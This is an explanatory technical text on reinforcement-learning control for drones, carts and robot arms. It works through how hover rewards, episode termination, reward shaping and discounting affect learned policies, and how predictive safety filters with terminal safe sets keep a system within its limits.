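A policy rewarded for closing the distance to the debris might learn to grab it and pull it in, which would send an uncontrolled object towards the spacecraft. A penalty would discourage this but could not rule it out, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues multiply every arm command by a factor that is close to zero when the debris is far away. The arms therefore barely move until the spacecraft is near, whatever the policy commands.

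## How should the reward for hovering and other stabilising tasks be designed?

Limits on torque, speed or position specify what a learner should avoid. The rest of the reward has to describe the task, which for many controllers is to bring a system to an equilibrium and keep it there. Hovering is the standard example, and three properties make its reward hard to design.

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is underactuated because it has only four motors to control movement along three axes and rotation about three. To move sideways, it has to tilt so that part of its thrust points towards the target, then tilt the other way to brake. Until the drone arrives, a reward for staying level therefore conflicts with a reward for reaching the target.

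Hovering is also unstable. If a drone holds its altitude with an uncorrected tilt of 5°, it drifts 0.43 m in one second and 1.7 m in two. Finally, hovering has no natural end before the battery runs out, so the designer has to divide it into episodes. How those episodes end matters as much as the reward for each step.

### The terms of a hover reward

Most hover rewards combine the same few terms. Two recent designs for the Crazyflie, a research drone weighing about 30 grams, show the main variants. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) subtracts quadratic costs from a survival bonus. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) mostly sums exponential rewards that peak at the target.

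| Term | Saj and colleagues | Lagos Suarez and colleagues (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −30d² | 0.25(0.6e^(−0.5h²) + 0.4e^(−20h²)) + 0.25e^(−4z²) |
| Velocity | −3v² | 0.1e^(−v²) |
| Attitude | −2ψ² (heading only) | 0.15e^(−0.5θ²) |
| Angular rate | −0.5ω² | none, but a limit ends the episode |
| Action smoothness | −1 and −0.5 times the squared changes in thrust and rotation commands | −0.1 times the squared change in motor commands |
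| Survival, per step | +4 | +0.05 |
| Crash | −100 | ends the episode |

Here d is the distance to the target, h and z are its horizontal and vertical parts, ψ is the heading error, and θ is the total orientation error. Only the ratios within a column matter, because multiplying every term by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

The position term defines the goal, and most of the others supply damping. A drone that passes through the target at 1 m/s has no position error at that instant, but the velocity term lowers its reward. The smoothness term discourages rapid motor switching, which a simulator may tolerate better than real hardware.

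Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, tested the importance of each reward term by removing it. They trained policies for hovering, landing, trajectory tracking and racing with PPO and, separately, with back-propagation through time, which computes exact gradients by differentiating through the simulated physics. In the first three tasks, performance fell whenever they removed the term for progress towards the target, smoothness, linear velocity or angular velocity. Racing depended mainly on a heavily weighted progress term. PPO also relied on one-off rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing. Back-propagation through time cannot use such rewards directly because they have no gradient, but it learned to hover in about 750 seconds, compared with 2,500 for PPO.

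### Quadratic costs and bounded rewards

A quadratic penalty is steep far from the target and almost flat close to it. With Saj and colleagues' weight, an error of 2 m would incur a penalty of 120 per step, but an error of 2 cm would incur only 0.012, or 0.3% of the survival bonus, so the learner gains little by removing it. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which quadratic rewards left notable steady-state errors and rewards based on absolute values reduced them. Absolute values help because they penalise small errors more heavily. A penalty of 15 per metre equals the quadratic penalty at half a metre but is 25 times as large at 2 cm. Sun and colleagues' example reward for hovering also uses unsquared distances.

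Exponential rewards have the opposite problem. The function e^(−δd²) stays between 0 and 1, so a bad start cannot outweigh everything else, but it is flat at the target and far away from it. It is steepest at d = 1/√(2δ), which is 1 m for δ = 0.5 and 16 cm for δ = 20. A single exponential can therefore guide the approach or the final positioning, but not both.

Lagos Suarez and colleagues add two of them together and call the result a dual-bandwidth reward. These are the values for their baseline policy, before the weight of 0.25 is applied.

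| Horizontal distance | Wide term, 0.6e^(−0.5d²) | Narrow term, 0.4e^(−20d²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| 1 m | 0.364 | 0.000 | 0.364 |
| 0.5 m | 0.530 | 0.003 | 0.532 |
| 0.2 m | 0.588 | 0.180 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 m | 0.597 | 0.327 | 0.925 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The wide term provides all of the increase in reward between 2 m and 1 m. Over the last 10 cm, the reward rises by 0.075, and 96% of that comes from the narrow term.

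Other designs address the same problem. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) uses one exponential for a robot whose targets can be 2.5 m away, and narrows it in steps as the error shrinks. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) gives a planar quadrotor a bounded reward for proximity. Because this reward levels off near the target, the paper adds a second term that restores the gradient there.

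### Tuning the response

The coefficients also determine how fast the drone moves. Lagos Suarez and colleagues changed both the coefficients and the conditions that end an episode to get an acrobatic policy and an inspection policy from the same design.

| | Acrobatic | Baseline | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and narrow δ, horizontal position | 4 and 20 | 0.5 and 20 | 4 and 150 |
| Velocity term | 0.08e^(−0.5v²) | 0.1e^(−v²) | 0.15e^(−1.5v²) |
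| Survival reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Speed that ends the episode | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Angular speed that ends the episode | 530 | 530 | 115 |
| Roll or pitch that ends the episode | no separate limit | no separate limit | 15° |
| Settling time | shortest | intermediate | longest |
| Steady-state error | within 2% | within 2% | within 2% |

All three policies also failed an episode if the drone sank below 10 cm or strayed more than 3 m from the target.

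Raising the wide δ from 0.5 to 4 makes the drone hurry because it earns less reward until it is close to the target. At a distance of 1 m, the baseline policy already earns 36% of the horizontal position reward, but the acrobatic policy earns 1%. However, at 2 m the acrobatic reward is practically zero, so it doesn't guide the drone toward the target. In the inspection policy, δ = 150 makes the final positioning more precise. At 2 cm from the target, the narrow term has lost 6% of its value, compared with 0.8% for δ = 20.

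Each policy trained for 6 million steps and then flew 100 simulated trials of 10 seconds from random positions and headings. In at least three quarters of the trials, the position did not overshoot along any axis, but the heading often did. The stricter limits slowed the start of training, and the inspection policy needed about 700,000 steps just to learn to survive.

The paper gives no unit for the speed limits. If they are in metres per second, a drone that kept to 0.2 m/s could cover only 2 m in a trial, and more than a fifth of the random starting points were farther away than that. From those points, the inspection policy would have had to exceed its training limit to settle in time.

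### When crashing scores better than flying

Saj and colleagues' reward shows how a survival bonus and a crash penalty interact. Their policy acts 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, and an episode ends with a penalty of 100 if the drone crosses a boundary 0.6 m from the target. Suppose that the drone stays still at distance d and that all other terms are zero. Each step earns 4 − 30d², which is negative beyond 0.37 m. Holding that position forever is worth

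(4 − 30d²)/(1 − 0.99) = 400 − 3,000d².

An immediate crash is worth −100. The two are equal at d² = 1/6, or d = 0.41 m, so beyond that distance staying put is worse than crashing. (The result barely changes if the sum stops after five seconds, the longest a training episode lasts.)

The following totals are for a drone that starts at rest 0.5 m from the target, again counting only position, survival and the crash.

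| Behaviour | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 m | −350 |
| Drifts over the boundary in 0.2 s and crashes | about −130 |
| Returns to the target in 1 s and hovers there | about +285 |

An agent that has learned to return will do so, because that is by far the best option. Early in training, however, the policy cannot yet return reliably. It can realistically only hover badly or crash, and the reward favours crashing, so it encourages the wrong behaviour when the policy is least skilled. Saj and colleagues' training still succeeded, and their adaptive controller later flew on a real Crazyflie.

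*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same effect for a simulated inverted pendulum, where ending the episode early becomes a false optimum if every step is penalised. *DERAIL* (2020) reduces the problem to three states, where the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or enter a state that ends the episode. The best policy is to end the episode at once if every step earns −1, and to keep moving if every step earns +1.

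A larger survival bonus or crash penalty can make holding still earn more reward than crashing. For this to be true everywhere inside Saj and colleagues' boundary, the penalty would have to exceed 680 or the bonus 9.8. But neither can be raised without limit. With a bonus of 4, a drone that hovers 10 cm off target earns 7.5% less than one that hovers perfectly, but with a bonus of 100 it earns only 0.3% less, a difference a learner can easily miss.

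### Rewards that are never negative

If the reward at every step is nonnegative, an agent can't increase its return by ending an episode early. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains walking robots, includes a constant survival reward partly to keep the total reward positive. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues go further and make every reward term nonnegative in their study of a four-legged robot with an arm, simulated under lunar gravity.

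Constraints as Terminations multiplies the reward by 1 − δ when the robot breaks a limit, which shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for high power consumption, a total of −2. If the same movement also breaks a torque limit and δ is 0.25, the total improves to −1.5. With δ = 1, as for the worst violations, it improves to zero. High power and high torque tend to occur together, so the power penalty often shrinks or disappears on the movements it is meant to discourage.

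Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace each penalty ψ with a reward e^(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. With μ = 1, the step in the example now earns 1 + e^(−3) = 1.05, and a violation can only reduce that reward. Their policy placed the robot's hand with mean errors of 3.2 cm and 6.8°. It broke no hard constraints, and it violated soft ones for up to ten times less time than a policy trained without constraints. They varied the constraints, the terrain and the soil in their experiments, but not the sign of the reward terms, so the case for making those terms positive rests on the algebra.

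Nonnegative rewards suit hovering because the task should continue, but they are risky for tasks that should end. If a drone receives 0.9 per step for hovering just above a landing pad, hovering forever gives a discounted return of 90 at γ = 0.99, so the reward for a landing that ends the episode must exceed 90.

### Termination and truncation

An episode can stop because something happened to the system or because its time limit ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), the documentation of a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulators, calls these termination and truncation. No rewards follow a termination, but a truncation only stops the recording of a task that could have continued.

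The distinction enters the learning algorithm through its estimate V of future reward. The target for the estimate at state s is

- r, if the episode terminated at the next state s′;
- r + γV(s′), if time ran out at s′, just as for any ordinary step.

If a drone hovers perfectly through a 250-step episode and earns 4 per step, its state is worth 400 throughout, because it could hover forever. If the learner treats the time limit as a termination, the same state appears to be worth 368 at the start and 4 at the last step. The policy does not observe the clock, so the learner has to fit one value to contradictory targets. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this a common mistake and recommends the second formula when only the time limit has ended the episode. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from this correction, particularly for simulated robots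 that often reach the time limit.

The code can be wrong even when the designer understands the difference. Training software often stores episodes one after another, so the state stored after a truncation is the first state of the next episode. As *rl-triton* (2026) explains, the program has to supply the correct continuation value separately.

The reverse error, recording a failure as a truncation, gives a crashed drone credit for a future it doesn't have. Whether an early stop looks attractive can depend entirely on this label. In an earlier paper, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor*, stop an episode when the drone tilts by more than 15°, with no specific penalty. While the drone is level and inside its permitted region, but not yet at the target, each step earns

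45 − 20 × (distance in metres + heading error in radians).

At 1 m from the target, this reward is negative if the heading is off by more than 72°, which is true of 60% of random headings. If the tilt counted as a termination, the learner would have an incentive to tip over, because that would end the losses. The paper calls it a truncation. If it means this in Gymnasium's sense, the incentive would disappear, because the learner would still estimate the value of continuing from the tilted state.

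### Starting with easier hovers

A reward can describe the task correctly and still be too hard to learn from. With the reward above, Lagos Suarez and colleagues trained one policy directly on the full task, with random positions, headings and velocities. After 100 million steps and 23 hours, the policy had failed to learn the task.

They then trained a second policy with the same reward and settings in three stages, an approach known as curriculum learning:

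- The drone takes off and hovers 1 m above a fixed starting point (11.5 million steps).
- It starts from random positions and orientations (15 million steps).
- It also starts with random linear and angular velocities (15 million steps).

This took 41.5 million steps and 11 hours, and the policy reached the target in all 30 simulated trials, usually in less than five seconds. In the first stage, the drone starts directly below the target and earns a positive reward from the beginning, which may be one reason the curriculum worked. However, the policy had not learned to keep a safe height on the way to the target. In five trials with high initial speeds or unfavourable orientations, the drone came close to the ground before it recovered.

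### Reaching a state and holding it

Many tasks combine a constraint on the path with a condition on the final state. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive how large the rewards for each should be. An episode in their setting ends when the system reaches its goal, breaks a limit or runs out of time. The reward has four parts:

- α, for reaching the goal;
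- a guidance reward with weight β, which grows as the goal gets closer;
- −λ, for breaking a limit;
- a charge of |μ| per unit of control cost.

For a system without noise or discounting, they prove that the best policy for this reward also solves the original problem if λ > α, β = 0 and |μ| < α/τ, where τ is the highest total cost of a policy that reaches the goal within the limits. Under these conditions, a successful episode always scores above zero because its costs, weighted by |μ|, total less than α. An episode with a violation always scores below zero, even if the goal and the violation coincide, so breaking a limit never scores better than reaching the goal within the limits.

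The guidance weight must be zero because the agent could otherwise collect guidance rewards instead of finishing. Learning without guidance is slow, so Ni and colleagues first train on easier versions of the problem that allow a small β. They use the resulting policies to estimate τ and to start the final stage.

They tested this on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the version that minimises movement, α was 10, λ was 10.5 and |μ| was 0.12. The agents could make at most 75 moves in an episode, which would cost 9 and still leave success worthwhile. Changing the weights by a factor of ten had the expected effects:

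| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| λ ten times smaller | more collisions |
| λ ten times larger | no loss of safety, but more moves |
| \|μ\| ten times larger | more failures to reach the goal |
| \|μ\| ten times smaller | no reduction in moves |
| β of 0.35 instead of 0 | more failures and more moves |

The theory covers reaching a goal, but a stabilising controller also has to stay there. Suppose the cart from the earlier sections starts at rest in the middle of its track and is rewarded for reaching x = 0.9 m as quickly as possible, and the episode ends when it arrives. The fastest policy accelerates all the way and arrives at 1.34 m/s. The cart then needs 0.9 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left, so it hits the wall. The reward is correct for the stated goal, but the goal doesn't cover what happens after the cart arrives.

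The designer can add a speed limit to the goal condition. If the cart must arrive at no more than 0.1 m/s, it can stop within 5 mm. The designer can also let the episode continue after arrival and reward each step spent at the target. Lagos Suarez and colleagues do this in their curriculum study, where a drone receives an extra 40 per step while it is nearly level and within a small tolerance of the target. This bonus nearly doubles the drone's reward and stops as soon as the drone drifts out.

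### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ni and colleagues set the guidance reward to zero in the final stage because it can distort the task. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a form of guidance that cannot. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), called a potential, that is higher in more promising states, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. When these additions are discounted and summed, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

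(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot influence, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. (The potential must be bounded for the sum to converge.)

If Φ = −100d for the drone that starts 0.5 m from its target, the three totals calculated earlier all rise by 50, to −300, about −80 and about +335. Their order is the same, but the learner now receives an immediate signal whenever the drone moves closer or farther away. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but it doesn't fix a bad objective, since staying put more than 0.41 m from the target still scores lower than crashing.

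States that terminate an episode need a potential of zero. When the drone crosses its boundary at 0.6 m, F is then 0 − (−60) = +60. This brings the sum of the shaping rewards to the same total as for every other policy, so it doesn't favour crashing, even though it looks like a bonus. If the designer instead keeps Φ = −60 after the crash, a crash at step T adds −60γᵀ to the total. This extra crash penalty may be useful, but it changes the task.

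The common progress reward, which rewards the reduction in distance at each step, is the same formula with γ = 1. A reward for being close, such as −30d² or the dual-bandwidth reward, does not have this form and changes which policy is best. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats policy invariance as one of the constraints, along with others such as simplicity, that a designer can impose on a reward when the true task is already known.

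### Why a high return does not prove stability

With discounting, a policy with the highest possible reward for hovering can be unstable. This can happen even for a linear system with a quadratic cost, a problem whose exact solution is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two state variables. Without any control, the system returns to its equilibrium, since both variables decay by 3% per step in the long run. For discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal controller makes it diverge. Stability returns above 0.12, and theory guarantees it for any such system if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

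Learning algorithms typically use 0.99, but whether that is close enough depends on the system. Consider a controller that acts 50 times a second on

x′ = 1.004x + 0.02u, with a cost of x² + 100u² per step.

Without control, x doubles every 3.5 seconds. The optimal feedback without discounting shrinks x by about 0.4% per step. With γ = 0.99, the optimal feedback only slows the growth, so x doubles every 5 seconds. The reward penalises control heavily and immediately, but discounting reduces the penalty for an error five seconds away to 8% of its full value, so the optimal policy lets the system drift away.

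The general reason involves Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall along every trajectory and so prove convergence. Without discounting, the optimal future cost is such a function. With discounting, de Brusse and colleagues explain, it is a Lyapunov function for a different system, in which every step is scaled down by √γ. This rules out only growth by a factor of more than 1/√γ per step. For γ = 0.99 at 50 steps per second, growth of almost 29% per second is still consistent with an optimal policy.

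The future cost can still help to certify stability, but the test may be much stricter than necessary. In an example from de Brusse and colleagues, the controller is stable for discount factors above 0.12. An established condition confirms stability only at 0.97 or higher, and their own condition confirms it at 0.30 or higher.

Discounting can also keep a system at a worse equilibrium, because the discounted gain from reaching a better one may be smaller than the reward lost on the way, as *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) points out. If a drone gets a reward of 3 per step where it is and could get 4 elsewhere, the discounted sum of the extra reward is 100 at γ = 0.99, so a drone that would lose 150 on the way should stay. At γ = 0.999 the sum is 1,000, and the same drone should move.

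These results apply to exact optimal policies, which a trained network only approximates, and the network's return is an average over the states it visited. Designers who need stability can raise the discount factor and check the resulting controller separately, or they can let the agent choose only among feedback gains already certified as stable, so that the guarantee no longer depends on the reward.

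## What is a terminal safe set, and why does a finite plan need one?

Penalties and rewards affect a policy only during training. When the policy is in use, a program can check each action before it reaches the motor. The program searches for a sequence of inputs that begins with this action and is predicted to keep the system within its limits. The prediction covers only a finite number of steps, so a plan can satisfy every limit up to its last step and still end in a state from which a crash is certain.

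Suppose the cart is in the middle of its track, moving right at 1 m/s, and a half-trained policy proposes full acceleration. The program makes ten decisions a second and plans three steps, or 0.3 s, ahead. Full acceleration passes the check because the cart would be only 0.345 m from the centre after 0.3 s. But it would then be moving at 1.3 m/s and need 0.845 m to stop, with only 0.655 m left before the wall. If the policy keeps proposing full acceleration, the program keeps accepting it until 0.5 s, when the cart is at 0.625 m, moving at 1.5 m/s, and the program can find no valid plan. Even under full braking, the cart hits the wall at 1.22 m/s.

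A terminal safe set prevents this. It is a safe set, usually a small one around an equilibrium, in which every plan must end. The designer also supplies a terminal controller that keeps the system in the set indefinitely. *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common design in predictive control, where the earlier steps of the plan must satisfy the real constraint and the last step must satisfy a stricter one.

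### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this idea into a filter for reinforcement learning. At every step, the learner proposes an input u_L, and the filter solves the following problem for a plan of N steps:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖
subject to

- s₀ = the current state,
- sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1,
- every sᵢ in the constraint set and every uᵢ within the input limits,
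- s_N in the terminal safe set.

The filter applies u₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again at the next step. If some valid plan begins with u_L, the minimum is zero and the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest input that begins a valid plan. Model predictive control (MPC) solves almost the same problem but minimises a task objective, so it replaces the learned policy instead of checking it.

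For the cart, the simplest terminal set contains every state at rest between the walls, and the terminal controller is u = 0. With a horizon of 15 steps (1.5 s), the same policy now produces a different result.

| Time | Position | Speed | Proposed input | Applied input | Where the plan comes to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1.00 m/s | +1 | +1 | 0.71 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.105 m | 1.10 m/s | +1 | +1 | 0.94 m |
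| 0.2 s | 0.220 m | 1.20 m/s | +1 | −0.5 | 1.00 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.338 m | 1.15 m/s | +1 | −1 | 1.00 m |

The filter accepts the first two proposals because the cart could still stop in time afterwards. Accepting the third would make a collision certain, so the filter brakes at half strength instead, which is the smallest change that leaves a valid plan. From then on only one valid plan remains, and the cart stops exactly at the wall after 1.5 s.

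### Why one valid plan guarantees the next

The filter is useful only if it always has a feasible plan. This property, called recursive feasibility, has a short proof that reuses the previous plan.

Suppose that a valid plan exists now, with inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} and states s₀, …, s_N. The filter applies u₀. If the model is exact, the system arrives at s₁. For the next step, drop the first input and append the one that the terminal controller κ would choose at the end:

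u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, κ(s_N).

This candidate meets every condition of the new problem:

- It starts at s₁, where the system now is.
- The states s₁ to s_{N−1} satisfied the constraints in the old plan, and s_N satisfies them because the terminal set lies inside the constraint set.
- The old inputs were within their limits, and κ uses only admissible inputs in the terminal set.
- The new last state, f(s_N, κ(s_N)), is in the terminal set because κ never lets the system leave it.

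So a valid plan exists at the next step too, and by induction at every later one. The real state is always the first state of a valid plan, so it always satisfies the constraints. At the cart's second step, for instance, the plan is one step of acceleration, twelve of full braking and two of waiting. The candidate for the third step is twelve steps of braking and three of waiting.

The filter does not have to follow the candidate plan, which only shows that the next problem has a solution. The plan it picks depends on what the learner proposes. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistent feasibility, which requires the controller to always pick the optimal plan, from strong feasibility, which allows it to pick any valid plan. The proof above holds for any valid plan, so it establishes strong feasibility.

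The argument requires a valid plan at the start, an exact model and an invariant terminal set. Without a terminal set, the old plan still supplies N − 1 valid inputs, but there may be no valid Nth input.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a slightly weaker terminal set, which the system may leave as long as the terminal controller satisfies the constraints forever. The appended step can then fail, so their algorithm falls back on the old plan and solves the problem with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. If the horizon shrinks to zero, the terminal controller takes over.

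The experiment used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185° on one side or −60° on the other. The terminal set contained all states within 30° of hanging and slower than 30° per second, with the motor off. This set is not invariant, because a frictionless pendulum one metre long that passes 30° at 30° per second swings on to about 32°, but that is still far inside the limits. A terminal set doesn't have to contain the goal, which here was at the opposite end of the swing. The filter only needs a way back to the set within the horizon, here 20 steps. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, the policy reached the upright position without breaking the limits. When the filter was removed, the learning policy broke them.

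### An ellipsoid for the cart

Standstill is an obvious terminal set for a cart. For systems with more complicated dynamics, the usual method starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and uses its optimal future cost as a Lyapunov function.

For the cart with state s = (x, v) and cost x² + v² + u², the Riccati equation, which characterises the optimal cost of a linear system, has the solution

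P = [√3, 1; 1, √3], with feedback u = −x − √3v.

The optimal future cost from s is sᵀPs = √3x² + 2xv + √3v². Under the feedback, this cost falls at the rate x² + v² + u², so a cart that starts in the ellipsoid sᵀPs ≤ c stays in it. We need the largest c for which the whole ellipsoid respects the limits. The largest position in the ellipsoid is √(c√3/2), which must not exceed 1, so c ≤ 1.155. The largest input the feedback uses there is √(c√3), which also must not exceed 1, so c ≤ 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

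The motor is therefore the tighter limit, and the terminal set is sᵀPs ≤ 0.577. This set also remains invariant if the controller acts only ten times a second. Its area is πc/√(det P) = 1.28, which is 24% of the maximal safe set's area of 5.33. At x = 0.5 m, the ellipsoid only contains speeds towards the wall of up to 0.12 m/s, although the cart could stop safely from 1 m/s.

Most of the loss comes from requiring one linear feedback that never reaches the motor's limit. The cart must brake fully at its true boundary, but a linear feedback brakes fully only at the edge of its range.

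### A longer horizon or a larger terminal set

The plan makes up for a small terminal set. A state needs only a valid path into the terminal set within N steps, and all states with such a path form a larger safe set, which the filter never has to compute. The following table gives the highest speed at which the cart may pass the centre of the track for two terminal sets. (It treats time as continuous.)

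| Horizon | Ellipsoid: top speed at the centre | Standstill: top speed at the centre | Standstill: share of the maximal safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.58 m/s | 0 m/s | 0% |
| 0.3 s | 0.75 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 22% |
| 0.5 s | 0.85 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 37% |
| 1.0 s | 1.05 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 69% |
| 1.5 s | 1.21 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 91% |
| 2.0 s | 1.35 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 100% |

With standstill as the terminal set, the cart may never go faster than it can stop within the horizon, but a 2 s horizon is enough to recover the entire maximal safe set. The ellipsoid is better for plans shorter than about 1.1 s, because the cart may still be moving when the plan ends. For longer plans it is worse, because the cart must both stop and return to the middle of the track, which takes 2.8 s from the far left at 2 m/s. A terminal set with no area can therefore be more useful than one that covers a quarter of the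 safe states, if it contains states wherever the system is likely to be.

Longer plans take longer to compute because each step adds a copy of the state and the input to the problem. A quadrotor model with ten state variables and four inputs has 700 unknowns for a one-second plan at 50 steps per second, and 1,400 for a two-second plan. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) treats computation time as proportional to the plan's length. The robot arm in that paper needed a new input every 5 ms, which limited plans to 35 steps, or 0.175 s.

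The shape of the terminal set also affects how hard the filter's problem is to solve. Schoellig and colleagues note that the problem is a quadratic programme, which solvers handle quickly and reliably, if the model is linear and the constraint set and terminal set both have flat faces. An ellipsoidal terminal set has a curved boundary, so the problem is no longer a quadratic programme. A nonlinear model makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may miss a valid plan.

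A designer can also enlarge the terminal set while the system runs. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) starts with an ellipsoid around hover and adds regions to it, so a plan of fixed length can end in more places. For a simulated quadrotor descending through a narrow slot, the paper compares this approach with keeping the original set and planning up to twice as far ahead.

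### Hovering and other places to end a plan

Hovering is a drone's natural equivalent of standstill. It is an equilibrium at any free position, so the plan can end near wherever the drone is. *Closed-Loop Model Identification and MPC-based Navigation of Quadcopters* (2024) uses this freedom in a controller for the Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial drone. The optimiser chooses the final steady state together with the inputs. To prove recursive feasibility, the paper shifts the previous plan and keeps its final steady state. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but its plans can end in a holding circle.

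Requiring exact hover at the end of the plan restricts the drone's speed, as requiring standstill does for the cart. If the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and plans one second ahead, it may never exceed 5 m/s. Allowing the plan to end anywhere in an ellipsoid around hover relaxes this limit a little. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses LQR to compute such an ellipsoid from seven quantities: the height error, three velocities and three angles. The set leaves out horizontal position, so the drone may drift sideways and still be in it. This works only if there is free space around the drone.

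LQR assumes linear dynamics, but a drone's dynamics are approximately linear only near hover. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves feasibility for a quadrotor using a feedback law computed from the linearised dynamics, together with a terminal set that is invariant under that law. If the terminal set is an ellipsoid, the linearisation becomes less accurate at its edge as the ellipsoid grows. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* therefore halves the level of its ellipsoid so that the feedback still moves the drone inwards under the nonlinear dynamics.

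A polytope, a region with flat faces, can fit the limits more closely than an ellipsoid. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes a filter that builds its terminal set from experience. Whenever the filter finds a plan that reaches the current terminal set with almost no constraint violation, it stores the starting state. It then removes outliers and uses the convex hull of the stored states, or an ellipsoid fitted to them, as the new terminal set. For a linear system with convex limits, any weighted average of two safe states is also safe, because the same weighted average of their plans is valid. This fails with obstacles. If a drone can hover on either side of a tree, the convex hull of the two positions includes the trunk. According to the paper, the expansion must remain highly conservative in practice.

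All these sets require the designer to know where the obstacles are. For robots in unknown surroundings, Derajić considers the main difficulty to be constructing a valid terminal set at runtime, since the set depends on obstacles that the robot may only just have detected. Even a hovering drone can be hit by a moving vehicle. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore certifies safety only up to a finite horizon, and notes that practitioners often omit the terminal constraint when they cannot construct the set online, because MPC often works well without it. MPC can succeed without the constraint when the plan is long enough to include the whole stop, as with the ten-step constraint on the braking car. But the designer then has to know that the horizon is long enough in every situation, and for a nonlinear system, showing this is often no easier than finding a terminal set.

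### A safe set that is not invariant

For a robot arm, designers can train a neural network to approximate the largest set of states from which the arm can still stop. The learned set is much larger than an ellipsoid, but it is not exactly invariant, and shrinking it until it contains only safe states doesn't necessarily make it invariant.

In the cart example, the polygon with corners at (x, v) = (−1, 2), (0, 1.4), (1, 0), (1, −2), (0, −1.4) and (−1, 0) covers 90% of the maximal safe set, and the cart can stop in time from every point in it. If a plan ends at the corner (0, 1.4), the cart is at 0.135 m and 1.3 m/s one step later, even under full braking. That is outside the polygon, where the highest speed at that position is 1.21 m/s. The cart is safe, but the last line of the recursive feasibility proof does not hold. If the cart keeps braking, it returns to the polygon after 14 steps,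 when it comes to rest at 0.98 m.

Receding-constraint MPC, introduced by Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, tolerates such excursions. Suppose the plan's last state, at step N, lies in the learned set. One control step later, that state is only N − 1 steps ahead, and the controller requires the new plan to be in the set at step N − 1. This is possible because the old plan already meets that requirement. The controller also places a soft constraint, with a heavy penalty, on the new plan's last state. If that state is in the set, the hard constraint moves back to step N. If not, the hard constraint moves one step closer at each control step, which gives the controller up to N attempts to find a plan that ends in the set.

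The original proof of recursive feasibility required only that the system could return to the set from each state in it within N steps, and the number of steps could differ between states. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found that this was a mistake, because replanning can change which state meets the hard constraint, and these changes could postpone the return forever. The corrected theorem requires a single K, no greater than N, such that the system can be back in the set after exactly K steps from every state in it. If the hard constraint is K steps before the end of the plan, the last state can then always be in the set, and a large enough penalty ensures that it is.

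The cart's polygon meets this condition with K = 20. From any state in the polygon, the cart can stop within 20 steps and stay at rest for any that remain, and the polygon contains every state in which the cart is at rest between the walls.

### Safe abort

A learned set may not satisfy even the weaker condition, so the method has a second safeguard, called safe abort. If the hard constraint reaches the front of the plan and the controller still has not found a new plan that ends in the set, the robot follows its last valid plan to the state that lies in the set. Meanwhile, the computer calculates a path from that state to a standstill. The robot then follows this path, stops, and can try the task again.

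Safe abort requires that every state in the set allow the robot to stop without breaking a limit, and that the computer find the stopping path in time. The set doesn't have to be invariant in any sense. A safety margin α helps with the first requirement. The network predicts the highest safe joint speed for each posture and direction of movement, and the controller allows only 1 − α times that speed.

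### Results on robot arms

Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues simulated a three-joint arm whose target was 0.05 rad from the limit of its first joint. Each controller started from the same 100 postures.

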